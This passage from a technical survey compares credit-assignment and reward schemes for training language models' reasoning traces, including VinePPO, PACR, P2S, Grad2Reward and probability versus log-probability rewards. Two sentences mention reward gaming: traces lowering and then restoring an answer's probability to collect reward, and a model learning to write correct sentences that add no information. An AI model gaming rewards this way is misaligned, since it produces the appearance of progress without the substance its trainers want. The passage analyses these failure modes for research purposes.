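Suppose some tokens are filler whose scores are independent of the advantage. Their contribution to the gradient averages to zero but adds noise. Each token's score averages to zero given the tokens before it, so the scores of different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add. If each of $F$ filler tokens has a score with variance $v$, they add $F\, v\, \mathbb{E}[A^2]$ to the variance of the estimate. This added variance grows in proportion to the amount of filler, while the expected gradient stays the same.

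Suppose each token is a choice between two equally likely words, with its own log-odds parameter, so that every score is 0.5 or −0.5. One token decides whether the advantage is 1 or −1, and the rest have no effect. The deciding token always contributes 0.5 in the right direction, while every other token contributes 0.5 or −0.5 at random. The variance of the gradient estimate from one trace of $T$ tokens is therefore $T - 1$ times the squared length of the true gradient. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the gradient's length takes about 2,500 traces of 100 tokens, or 25,000 traces of 1,000 tokens. One trace would be enough if only the deciding token received credit.

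Real traces are less extreme, because the model gives many tokens a probability close to 1. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a score variance of about 0.01 in this setting, compared with 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.5. The noise therefore depends mostly on how many uncertain choices a trace contains.

### What ideal credit would look like

Let $V(z_{\le t})$ be the expected gain if the model continues from the first $t$ tokens of a trace, averaged over everything it might write next. The ideal credit for a token is the change in this expectation when the model adds the token:

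$$c_t = V(z_{\le t}) - V(z_{<t}).$$

When these changes are added up, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = V(z_{\le T}) - V(\varnothing) = r(z) - \mathbb{E}[r].$$

The ideal credits for a trace's tokens sum to the trace's gain minus the average gain for its context, which is the advantage that a perfect baseline would give.

Using $c_t$ in place of $A(z)$ leaves the average gradient unchanged. Averaging the final gain over continuations removes the randomness of the later tokens, much as scoring the known answer removes the randomness of sampling one. The term $V(z_{<t})$ is an ordinary baseline, and subtracting it adds no bias because it depends only on earlier tokens.

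For example, suppose that the three traces for the circle problem all begin by restating the equation. Traces A and B then complete the square correctly, while C makes its sign error. A and B both set $34 - c$ equal to 1, then A solves for $c$ and B stops. Each trace has a probability of one third, so the expected gain starts at 0.62 nats, the average of 2.08, 0.69 and −0.92. After a trace completes the square correctly, only A and B remain possible, so the expected gain rises to 1.39 nats.

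| Step | Credit in A | Credit in B | Credit in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the equation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2. Complete the square | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.54 |
| 3. Set the result equal to 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4. Solve for $c$, or stop | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| Total, apart from rounding | 1.46 | 0.07 | −1.54 |

Trace B contains a good step and a bad one whose credits nearly cancel. A single advantage of 0.07 for the whole trace would do little to reinforce the correct algebra or discourage the early stop. Step 3 gets no credit, although the solution needs it, because ideal credit measures the effect of the model's choices, and the model always takes that step once it has completed the square.

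Computing $V$ exactly would require a sum over all possible continuations, so every practical method estimates it or substitutes something cheaper.

### Learned value functions

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network, called the value network, to predict the final reward from a partial trace. One forward pass gives a prediction at every token. Yang and colleagues note that this network is usually about as large as the model itself, so its main drawback is the extra memory and training it needs. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports that the value network for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB of memory, including the optimizer's data.

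Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured the accuracy of such a network, using DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems with a 0/1 reward. They estimated the true value at each step by sampling 256 continuations. At first, few of the network's predictions fell within 0.05 of this value, and the share rose to only 65% during training. When they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network identified the best one little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a trace. They suspect that the network memorizes the openings of solutions, which resemble its training data, and fails on the more varied later steps.

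The network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in reward, so it was not undertrained by the usual measure. But a network can probably reach such figures by learning which problems are easy, which does not help it choose between two next steps for the same problem.

### Fresh continuations from intermediate points

VinePPO does without the value network. It returns to each intermediate step of a trace, has the model write $K$ new continuations from there, and uses their average reward as the value of that point:

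$$\hat V(z_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\text{continuation } k).$$

Every token in a step gets the same credit, which is the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it. Each value is estimated by averaging $K$ rewards, with $K = 9$ by default. The estimate is unbiased for any $K$, but it is noisy. At a success rate of one half, the average of nine 0/1 rewards has a standard error of 0.17, while most steps in the experiments changed the chance of success little or not at all. Accuracy improved as $K$ rose from 1 to 3 to 9.

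VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and methods that assign one advantage to the whole trace, on both MATH and GSM8K. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in less total time, 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller.

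The time comparison is with PPO, which has to train a value network. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the harder comparison with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives every token the trace's standardized group advantage and needs no value network. They cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each point. If the cuts are evenly spaced, one continuation from each point adds up to about 2.5 times the solution's length, so four from each add up to about ten times its length. The continuations would then make up about 10/11 of all generated tokens, which agrees with the 91% they measured.

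With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH and a verifier's reward, this method scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO after the same number of updates. But its 50 updates used as many tokens as 584 updates of GRPO. The table shows accuracy relative to GRPO, in percentage points, for three numbers of continuations and for two uses of a small value function, a linear regression on the model's internal activations.

| Source of token credit | Equal generated tokens | Equal training time |
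|---|---|---|
| 4 continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Regression, change in value as credit | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Regression, value as baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

In a further test with longer solutions, a variant modelled on VinePPO scored 1.1 points below GRPO at equal training time, and none of the four methods tested did better than all the others. The variant used neither VinePPO's nine continuations at every step nor its task-specific fine-tuning, so the result doesn't refute the original experiments. But it suggests that much of VinePPO's time advantage came from the extra computation and inaccuracy of PPO's value network.

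Poor credit does not seem to explain these losses. In a separate comparison at equal numbers of updates, Singh and colleagues looked at the part of the update that no reweighting of whole solutions could produce. For the continuation-based reward, this part aligned well with an independent estimate of the true gradient (cosine 0.84). Still, adding the reward with a small weight did not detectably change accuracy, and a large weight lowered it by 12.4 points.

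These experiments used 0/1 rewards. With predictive gain, each continuation would end in a teacher-forced pass over the target, and one bad continuation could distort the average. If the answer's probability after one of nine continuations were one in a million instead of 0.40, the estimated value would fall by 1.4 nats, about as much as trace A's advantage.

### The target's likelihood after each step

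A known target allows a much cheaper estimate. The program cuts the trace after each step, appends the true answer and reads off its log-probability. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, define the gain of step $k$ as

$$C_k = \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z_{\le k}) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z_{<k}),$$

where $k$ now counts steps. They insert a phrase such as "So the final answer is" before the answer, so that the model expects one. The gains telescope to the predictive gain of the whole trace against a no-trace reference. No new text has to be generated, and a program that stores its computations for the trace only needs to process the phrase and the answer again at each cut. For 20 steps and a ten-token answer, that is a few hundred tokens, while a 500-token proof would take at least 10,000.

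The method's weakness is that it measures how well the model could answer *immediately*, whereas ideal credit depends on where the reasoning is likely to lead. In both trace A and trace B, the probability of "33" is 0.10 after step 3, where trace B stops. Suppose it is 0.05 after step 1 and 0.08 after step 2.

| Step in trace A | Probability of "33" | Likelihood gain | Ideal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
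| 1. Restate the equation | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2. Complete the square | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 3. Set the result equal to 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| 4. Solve for $c$ | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

Two thirds of the likelihood gain goes to the step that states the answer. A step that only helps a later one can get a zero or negative score.

Summing the gains from step $k$ to the end corrects this bias. The sum equals the final log-probability minus the log-probability before step $k$. This is the usual reward with a baseline that depends only on earlier steps, so the average gradient is correct. However, the sum brings back the noise from later steps. Yoon and colleagues use a discounted sum, in which later gains count for less.

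They found that the gains were related to the quality of the reasoning. A larger share of steps raised the answer's probability in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. Among correct solutions, the share was larger when GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent. In one example, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas for a cubic equation had a gain of 4.83 nats, far more than the routine algebra around it.

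Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that a step written by a model given the answer never lowers the answer's log-probability on average. The proof applies Bayes' rule, which requires the answer's probability before a step to equal its average over all the steps that might follow. Under that assumption, Jensen's inequality implies that steps written without the answer, which are the ones sampled in training, lower the log-probability on average. This conclusion does not apply to real models, because a model that must answer immediately cannot average over reasoning it has not yet done.

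Yoon and colleagues trained with the step gains added to a verifier's reward and compared this with two alternatives. One used only the verifier's reward, and the other gave each trace a single bonus for the share of its steps that raised the answer's probability. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Verifier only | One bonus per trace | Credit per step | Improvement from step credit | Improvement without AIME |
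|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7% | 42.6% | 44.2% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 51.0% | 52.6% | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement in the two Qwen2.5 models comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. With AIME 2024 excluded, per-step credit still beats the single bonus by 1.1 and 0.4 points on these models but trails it by about half a point on Qwen3-4B. The learning curves plot accuracy against training steps, so they don't account for the compute used by the extra passes. The evidence for per-step credit from likelihood is encouraging but limited, and Singh and colleagues did not include this method in their equal-compute comparison.

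The method for turning gains into advantages also mattered. Subtracting a leave-one-out baseline, which penalizes steps with below-average returns, made the model learn faster at first but level off early. Scaling the returns to between 0 and 1 gave higher final accuracy but made the credit estimate biased.

If a method rewards increases in the answer's probability without penalizing decreases, a trace can earn reward by lowering the probability with a confusing remark and then raising it again. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this by rewarding a step only if it raises the answer's log-probability above the highest level that any earlier step reached, so repetition earns no reward. Empty steps have been a problem in related work. When *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded each sentence that a separate model judged faithful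 to the source text, the trained model learned to write correct sentences that added no information.

### Segment rewards

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, score the segments of a trace by comparing them with a reference solution, which the model writes itself:

1. The model sees the question with its answer and writes several candidate solutions. The program keeps the well-formed one that makes the answer most probable.
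2. The program cuts each ordinary trace, written without the answer, into segments of equal size.
3. After each segment except the last, it measures how much the trace so far raises the log-probability of a remaining part of the reference solution, compared with a masked version of the trace. It tries every possible starting point in the reference and keeps the largest gain.
4. The last segment's score is the log-probability of the true answer.

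With $K$ candidates and $m$ segments, this method takes on the order of $K + m^2$ forward passes per trace. It can give credit to a good beginning even when the final answer is wrong. But a trace that takes a different valid route may score badly, because the reference the model wrote follows only one route.

P2S scores segments of a trace but assigns the same credit to every token in it. That credit is a weighted average of the segment scores that favors later segments. P2S uses this average only when no trace in the group gives a correct answer, so the scores mainly serve to rank failed attempts.

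On DROP, a reading comprehension test that involves arithmetic and sorting, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 70.7% with P2S. It reached 68.4% without the segment reward and 67.6% with RLPR, which rewards only the probability of the final answer. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 2.9 points higher with the segment reward than without it. Weighting all segments equally gave 68.0%, and choosing the reference solution at random gave 66.2%, both worse than leaving the segment reward out. All runs used the same random seed.

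### Credit from gradients

The gradients of a trained network can also be used to estimate which input tokens affected its output. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does this with a language model that judges responses, computing the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's decision with respect to each token's embedding, the vector the network uses to represent it. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives an approximate measure of the token's influence, and a softmax turns these measures into positive shares of the reward that sum to 1. One backward pass covers the whole response. The same calculation would work with the log-probability of a known target. But because every share is positive, a harmful step in a successful response still receives some of the reward.

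In tests on mathematics, Grad2Reward has shown little benefit over GRPO. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each method and averaged the results over ten runs. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, Grad2Reward solved 7.8% at the first attempt and GRPO 8.0%. On the 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament, Grad2Reward solved 2.6% and GRPO 2.4%. These differences are well within the variation between runs. However, Grad2Reward is mainly intended for open-ended tasks, where a judge's decision may depend more on particular passages than a final numerical answer does. Zheng and colleagues' own method compares the gradient of a correct trace with that of an expert's solution and gives only one number per trace.

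*Self-Distilled RLVR* obtains token credit from the model's own probabilities. The model assesses each token with access to privileged context, meaning information that it would not normally have, and the verifier's reward decides the direction of the update. Bayes' rule explains why this can work. If the privileged context is the answer, the likelihood gain of a step equals the logarithm of how much more probable the step becomes once the model knows the answer:

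$$C_k = \log \frac{p_\theta(z_k \mid x, y, z_{<k})}{p_\theta(z_k \mid x, z_{<k})}.$$

One extra pass over the trace could then score all its tokens. The equality depends on the same idealized assumption as the proof in *PACR*, so the two kinds of credit can differ in practice.

### One number for each position in a document

*RLP* describes its reward as dense and as giving credit at every position. These are positions in the document, and each can have its own trace and gain. Averaged over all positions, the expected gain equals the reduction in cross-entropy per token for the whole document. A trace does not affect the reward at any other position, because the model always reads the true preceding text and not its earlier traces. Assigning credit across positions therefore requires no value function.

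Within a trace, the reward is as sparse as a verifier's. A single number, based on one predicted token, multiplies the gradients of up to 2,048 trace tokens. Quiet-STaR scores several of the tokens that follow a trace, but it still gives the whole trace a single reward.

### Dividing by the length of the trace

GRPO and *RLP* divide each trace's loss by its number of tokens, so each token gets a weight of $A(z)/|z|$. With an advantage of 1, the weight is 0.01 in a trace of 100 tokens and 0.001 in a trace of 1,000. This keeps long traces from dominating a batch just because they have more tokens, and limits the noise they add.

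The objection to dividing by trace length is that it changes what training rewards. Short good traces get a stronger push per token than long ones, and long bad traces get a weaker penalty per token than short ones, so training favors longer traces when the model fails. Subtracting a baseline also changes the expected gradient, because the scores no longer average to zero once each is divided by its trace's length. *RLP* proves that its gradient estimate is unbiased without this division, but its published algorithm includes it. Yoon and colleagues build on Dr. GRPO, a variant that reduces bias by dividing by neither the length nor the standard deviation.

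The choice of length normalization may matter little in practice. Tang and colleagues report that dividing by the length of the trace, or by the combined length of trace and answer, made no significant difference to JEPO. It is unclear whether they compared the two divisors with each other or with no division. Either result would be plausible if the traces for a question had similar lengths, since they would all be divided by nearly the same number. Dividing by the target's length is a separate choice.

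### How much length is worth paying for

*RLP* varied the maximum length of a trace for Qwen3-1.7B, with 16 traces per context.

| Maximum length (tokens) | Mathematics | Science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.12% | 21.88% | 11.50% |
| 128 | 1.47% | 18.45% | 9.96% |
| 256 | 5.02% | 23.14% | 14.08% |
| 512 | 22.63% | 26.67% | 24.65% |
| 1,024 | 45.65% | 32.14% | 38.89% |
| 2,048 | 48.06% | 36.29% | 42.17% |
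| 4,096 | 47.98% | 36.45% | 42.21% |

With limits of 512 tokens or fewer, the models ended up below the untrained model's 34.03%. At 64 tokens, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.16% to 2.84%. A lack of useful reasoning alone can't easily explain such a large drop, since the untrained model already solved over half of these problems. More likely, the models learned to write fragments too short to contain a solution, or the tests cut their answers off. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how useful a well-written short trace would be. The science tests are multiple-choice, so guessing kept those scores from falling as far.

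Raising the maximum trace length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens added 3.28 points, but doubling it again to 4,096 added only 0.04. Even at 2,048, the 16 traces for one context can contain 32,768 tokens, all to score the prediction of a single next token. A batch of 512 contexts can require nearly 17 million.

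## Choosing between probability and log-probability rewards

Most formulas so far have used the target's log-probability as the reward. VeriFree uses the probability itself, and several other rewards can be computed from the same kind of teacher-forced pass. These rewards differ in how much weight they give hard questions and in how they treat a single bad trace. On long targets, some provide almost no training signal.

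### The candidate rewards

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to target token $t$ after a trace and the true preceding tokens. VeriFree uses the product of these probabilities as the reward. LaTRO uses the sum of their logarithms, as does the likelihood reward in *GeneralThinker*. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities. *NOVER* (2025) ranks the traces in a group by the target's perplexity and bases the reward on the rank. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) has the model write its own answer $a$ and bases the reward on how probable the reference answer is across traces that could have led to $a$.

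| Reward | Formula | Where used |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $p = \prod_t p_t$ | VeriFree |
| Mean token probability | $\frac{1}{n} \sum_t p_t$ | RLPR |
| Log-probability | $\log p = \sum_t \log p_t$ | LaTRO, single-trace JEPO |
| Log-probability per token | $\frac{1}{n} \log p$ | Tests by Kwiatkowski and colleagues |
| Perplexity rank | Rank of $p^{-1/n}$ within the group | NOVER |
| Conditional expectation reward | $\mathbb{E}\big[p_\theta(y \mid x, z') \mid a\big]$ | Xiao and colleagues |

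Predictive gain belongs in the log-probability row, because a shared reference score cancels when training compares traces within a group.

For a given target, the probability, its logarithm and the log-probability per token all rank traces in the same order. Mean token probability can reverse that order. Suppose the target has two tokens, and one trace gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The product is 0.09 and the mean is 0.50. A trace that gives each token a probability of 0.4 has a higher product, 0.16, but a lower mean, 0.40.

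Yu and colleagues prefer the mean of the token probabilities to their product because one unlikely token, perhaps only a synonym, can make the product very small. In their example, the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.537 to 0.550. But averaging also weakens the signal when a single token, such as a minus sign, decides whether the answer is right.

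NOVER's ranking favours long traces because, before comparing perplexities, it divides the target's negative log-probability by $1 + \log |z|$, where $|z|$ is the length of the trace, as well as by $n$. For example, a 200-token trace that gives the target an average log-probability of −1.1 nats per token ranks ahead of a 100-token trace that gives it −1.0. A separate efficiency reward counteracts this by favouring traces that have both a lower perplexity and fewer tokens than others in the group.

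### How the rewards treat the same three traces

Two rewards can rank traces in the same order but reinforce different ones. The table gives leave-one-out advantages for the circle problem. NOVER rewards only the best trace on tasks with one correct answer, and rewards every trace according to its rank on open-ended tasks. The table leaves out NOVER's adjustment for trace length.

| Reward | A (0.40) | B (0.10) | C (0.02) |
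|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.34 | −0.11 | −0.23 |
| Log-probability | 2.19 | 0.11 | −2.30 |
| Rank, every trace rewarded | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Rank, best trace only | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Trace B, which sets up the right equation and stops, becomes slightly more likely under the log-probability reward and less likely under the probability reward. This is because the log-probability reward compares it with the geometric mean of the other two traces, 0.09, and the probability reward compares it with their arithmetic mean, 0.21. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so a trace with a positive advantage under probability also has one under log-probability, but the reverse does not always hold. Log-probability therefore tends to reinforce mediocre traces that avoid very low probabilities, while probability mainly reinforces the best ones.

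The difference grows when one trace is terrible. If trace C gave the answer a probability of one in a million, avoiding C would dominate the update with log-probability rewards, as in the earlier example. With probability rewards, the advantages would be 0.35, −0.10 and −0.25, almost the same as before. The traces' ranks would not change.

### Hard questions and long targets

The two kinds of reward also weight questions differently. As in the comparison of REINFORCE with TRICE, ordinary reinforcement learning follows $\nabla \pi$, where $\pi$ is the model's success rate on a question, and maximum likelihood follows $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time therefore gets 100 times more weight under maximum likelihood. *RL2ML* (2026) gives an expansion that connects the two:

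$$\nabla \log \pi = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla \big(1 - (1-\pi)^k\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The first term of the sum is $\nabla \pi$, so *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood.

MaxRL, the method in that paper, gets closer to maximum likelihood with a 0/1 reward. It adds up the scores of the successful attempts and divides by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. With $N$ attempts, the average update contains the first $N$ terms of the sum. For the 1% question and eight attempts, the weight is 7.7, compared with 1 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 100 for the full logarithm. The update is still zero when every attempt fails. A log-probability reward does not need any attempt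 to succeed, but averaging the logarithms over traces gives a lower bound on $\log \pi$.

The probability reward is practically zero on long targets. A 100-token proof with an average log-probability of −1.11 nats per token, roughly the level that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reaches after training, has a probability of about $10^{-48}$. This is below the smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A trace that made the proof 20 nats more probable would multiply the probability reward by almost 500 million but leave it practically zero, whereas the log-probability reward would rise by 20.

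Dividing by the group's standard deviation would restore the size of the advantages, if the program used logarithms to keep the probabilities from all rounding to zero. But the probabilities of a long target usually differ by enormous factors, so the best trace would account for nearly all of the group's total probability, and the others would get almost equally low advantages. This would be close to NOVER's rule, which rewards only the best trace.

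### A direct comparison

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards while holding the training procedure nearly constant. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000 mathematics problems) have short answers. The other two datasets, about 50,000 proofs from Numina and about 50,000 general instructions with written responses from Alpaca, have long answers. They sampled groups of 4 for all four datasets, and also ran the short-answer datasets separately with groups of 32. All the rewards except JEPO's used the same leave-one-out baseline.

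The 0/1 reward requires the answer to match the reference exactly. Its actual values, listed in the paper's appendix, are 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise, so it also rewards correct formatting. The table shows results for Llama on MATH with groups of 32, averaged over two training runs. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, and lower perplexity means a better prediction of the reference answer.

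| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.13% | 10.77% | 67.29 |
| 0/1 reward | 42.74% | 41.36% | 13.87 |
| Probability | 44.19% | 41.39% | 7.14 |
| Mean token probability | 43.95% | 38.38% | 2.95 |
| Log-probability | 43.30% | 34.66% | 2.21 |
| Log-probability per token | 43.66% | 34.83% | 2.25 |
| SFT without traces | 14.43% | 10.00% | 2.63 |

All the rewards lead to about the same greedy accuracy. With sampling, the model trained on the log-probability reward scores almost 7 points lower than the one trained on the 0/1 reward, but it has far lower perplexity. Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since SFT predicts the reference answers better than the model trained on the 0/1 reward but solves only a third as many problems.

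Suppose that after similar traces the correct answer is "33" 60% of the time and "35" the other 40%, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. A model maximizes expected log-probability by giving the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and maximizes expected probability by putting everything on "33". Greedy decoding gives 60% accuracy in both cases. When answers are sampled, the first model is right only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$), and the second is right 60% of the time. The first model has a perplexity of 1.96. The second model's perplexity is infinite, or 6.3 if it leaves a probability of 0.01 for "35".

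Kwiatkowski and colleagues give a similar interpretation. A probability reward is nearly the same whether the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 or zero, while a log-probability reward is far lower at zero. Models trained on log-probability therefore keep some probability on every plausible answer. Their lower sampled accuracy does not imply worse reasoning, and anyone who needs a single answer can decode greedily.

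The other short-answer results with groups of 32 are similar:

| Model and dataset | Greedy, 0/1 | Greedy, log-prob. | Sampled, 0/1 | Sampled, log-prob. | Perplexity, 0/1 | Perplexity, log-prob. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH | 55.85% | 56.84% | 55.36% | 44.18% | 8.25 | 1.55 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.55% | 32.40% | 28.54% | 17.97% | 16.89 | 2.30 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.30% | 37.92% | 38.56% | 25.79% | 34.85 | 1.80 |

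The paper states that every likelihood-based reward beat the 0/1 reward at this group size. Qwen on DeepScaleR is a slight exception, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. The gain in greedy accuracy is sizeable only for Llama on DeepScaleR.

Tang and colleagues also found that training on a verifier's reward did not improve the probability of held-out reference answers on Numina. They point out that their verifier accepts many forms of an answer, so the model can improve without making the reference form more likely. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kwiatkowski's 0/1 reward accepts only the reference form and still gives poor perplexities. Overconfidence probably explains much of the rest.

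On long answers, perplexity was the only measure of quality:

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 3.27 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 3.27 | 4.84 | 3.66 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 2.46 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Log-probability per token | 3.06 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.44 |
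| JEPO | 3.04 | 2.78 | 2.57 | 2.45 |
| SFT without traces | 3.04 | 2.77 | 2.56 | 2.44 |

As expected, the probability reward did not change perplexity on proofs. The paper concludes that log-probability is the only reward that works well in every setting, but mean token probability comes close. It is at most 0.03 behind on long answers and matches the others in greedy accuracy on short ones. Its clearest weakness is perplexity on short answers, which is worse than SFT's for Llama.

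No reward beat SFT on long answers. With the rewards that worked, the traces shrank to almost nothing, so the improvement came mainly from the prediction term, which is itself a form of SFT. These results show which rewards let a model learn long answers, but they give little evidence about which one teaches it to write useful traces.

### Results for VeriFree, RLPR and NOVER

Zhou and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, VeriFree was level with a trained verifier at 1.7 billion parameters, ahead by 0.5 points at 4 billion and slightly ahead at 8 billion. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test covering 285 disciplines, VeriFree led by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 points at the same three sizes. The probability reward thus does at least as well as a verifier when the training data contain only very short answers.

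They also report a correlation of 0.82 between accuracy on MMLU-Pro and the average probability of the reference answers during training, and consider this probability a good proxy for reasoning ability. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, since any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

Yu and colleagues trained on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, with no limit on answer length. They tested the models on seven benchmarks, three of them mathematical, and compared RLPR with a rule-based verifier. The average accuracies were:

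| Model | Before training | Rule-based verifier | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9% | 25.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 52.6% | 53.6% |

With the Qwen model, training on a verifier model's judgments reached 52.0% and VeriFree reached 49.4%. The rules were at a disadvantage on this kind of data. On general questions, they ranked a response that human annotators had marked correct above one marked incorrect only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The trained verifier did so 69% of the time, and mean token probability did considerably better than both.

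In the paper's ablation, replacing mean token probability with sequence likelihood lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. VeriFree, which also uses a product of probabilities, reached 47.6% in the same paper, so such a reward does not always lower accuracy this much. Long answers probably caused the drop, since VeriFree's data excluded them. It is also unclear whether the ablation used the product or its $n$th root. The formula takes the root, but the discussion describes a tenfold fall in reward when one token becomes ten times less likely, which happens only without the root.

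RLPR also subtracts the answer's mean token probability without a reasoning trace and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction alone would cancel within a group, but the cutoff gives the same reward to all traces that are worse than no trace. Leaving out this step lowered the score by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva, a test of mathematics and science problems.

NOVER's experiments cover a wider range of tasks, including story writing, translation and questions about social situations. Averaged over seven datasets, its 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 39.4%, compared with 30.5% for SFT, and its 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.3%, compared with 38.9%. The SFT models learned to answer without reasoning, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of ranking from that of writing traces.

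SFT beat NOVER on FANToM, scoring 29.7% to NOVER's 23.4% with the larger model. Some of the test's questions about a conversation rest on false premises and have no answer. *NOVER* attributes its lower score to the pre-trained model, which rarely declines such questions, so training has few refusals to reinforce. The reference answers do contain refusals, but NOVER uses these answers only to score traces. A prediction term would train the model on them directly.

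### Do log-probability rewards trail verifiers?

In JEPO's experiments on MATH, the single-trace version, whose reward is the plain log-probability, did worse than training with a verifier's reward. Zhou and colleagues cite this result in favour of VeriFree and suggest that using the logarithm subtly changes the objective, but they did not train a model on the log-probability reward themselves. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did, and they attribute JEPO's result to sampled decoding.

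Their runs with groups of four, the size used for JEPO, largely support this explanation. With sampled answers, the group version of JEPO beat the plain log-probability reward by 3.5 to 6.2 points in all four combinations of model and dataset. With greedy decoding, the difference ranged from −0.7 to 2.6 points.

Decoding may not fully explain the difference between the two rewards, however. With groups of four and greedy decoding, the log-probability reward still trailed the 0/1 reward by 1.5 points on MATH with both models and by 1.7 points on DeepScaleR with Qwen. It led by 2.8 points on DeepScaleR with Llama. The runs varied by up to 2.7 points, so these gaps could be due to chance. They could also mean that log-probability rewards need larger groups, since a single terrible trace distorts the comparison more when there are only three others.

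The two studies also used different baselines. JEPO's verifier recognized equivalent expressions, while Kwiatkowski's 0/1 reward required an exact match. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on MATH problems, a rule-based checker led to average scores 6 to 7 points higher than exact matching did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also graded their tests by exact match, which suits their 0/1 reward. Even so, a log-probability reward that performs as well as exact matching may not perform as well as a good verifier. When a reliable checker exists for short answers, the evidence gives little reason to replace it.

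### Whether to average over the target's length

Tang and colleagues advise against dividing the log-probability by the target's length and report that JEPO does not work well on proofs with this normalization. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the plain log-probability reward performs almost the same with and without length normalization. Yu and colleagues say length normalization is redundant under GRPO but may be crucial for algorithms that do not standardize rewards within a group.

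These findings are compatible because the effect of the division depends on the rest of the algorithm. In Kwiatkowski's experiments, the division shrinks the trace term and the prediction term by the same factor. The optimizer adapts its step size to the typical size of the gradient, so the division mainly changes the relative weight of different examples. Under GRPO, the division has no effect because standardizing the rewards cancels it.

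JEPO averages probabilities before taking the logarithm, so dividing the proof's log-probability by its token count changes how strongly JEPO favours good traces. If the log-probability of a 500-token proof differs by 10 nats between two traces, the division reduces the ratio of their weights in the prediction term from about 22,000 to 1.02, and the model trains almost equally on both.

The division also upsets the balance between JEPO's two terms. Standardizing the advantages restores the trace term to its usual size, but the prediction term stays 500 times smaller. Tang and colleagues found that multiplying the prediction term by 0.01 already slowed learning on proofs considerably, so a factor of 0.002 may well explain the failure.

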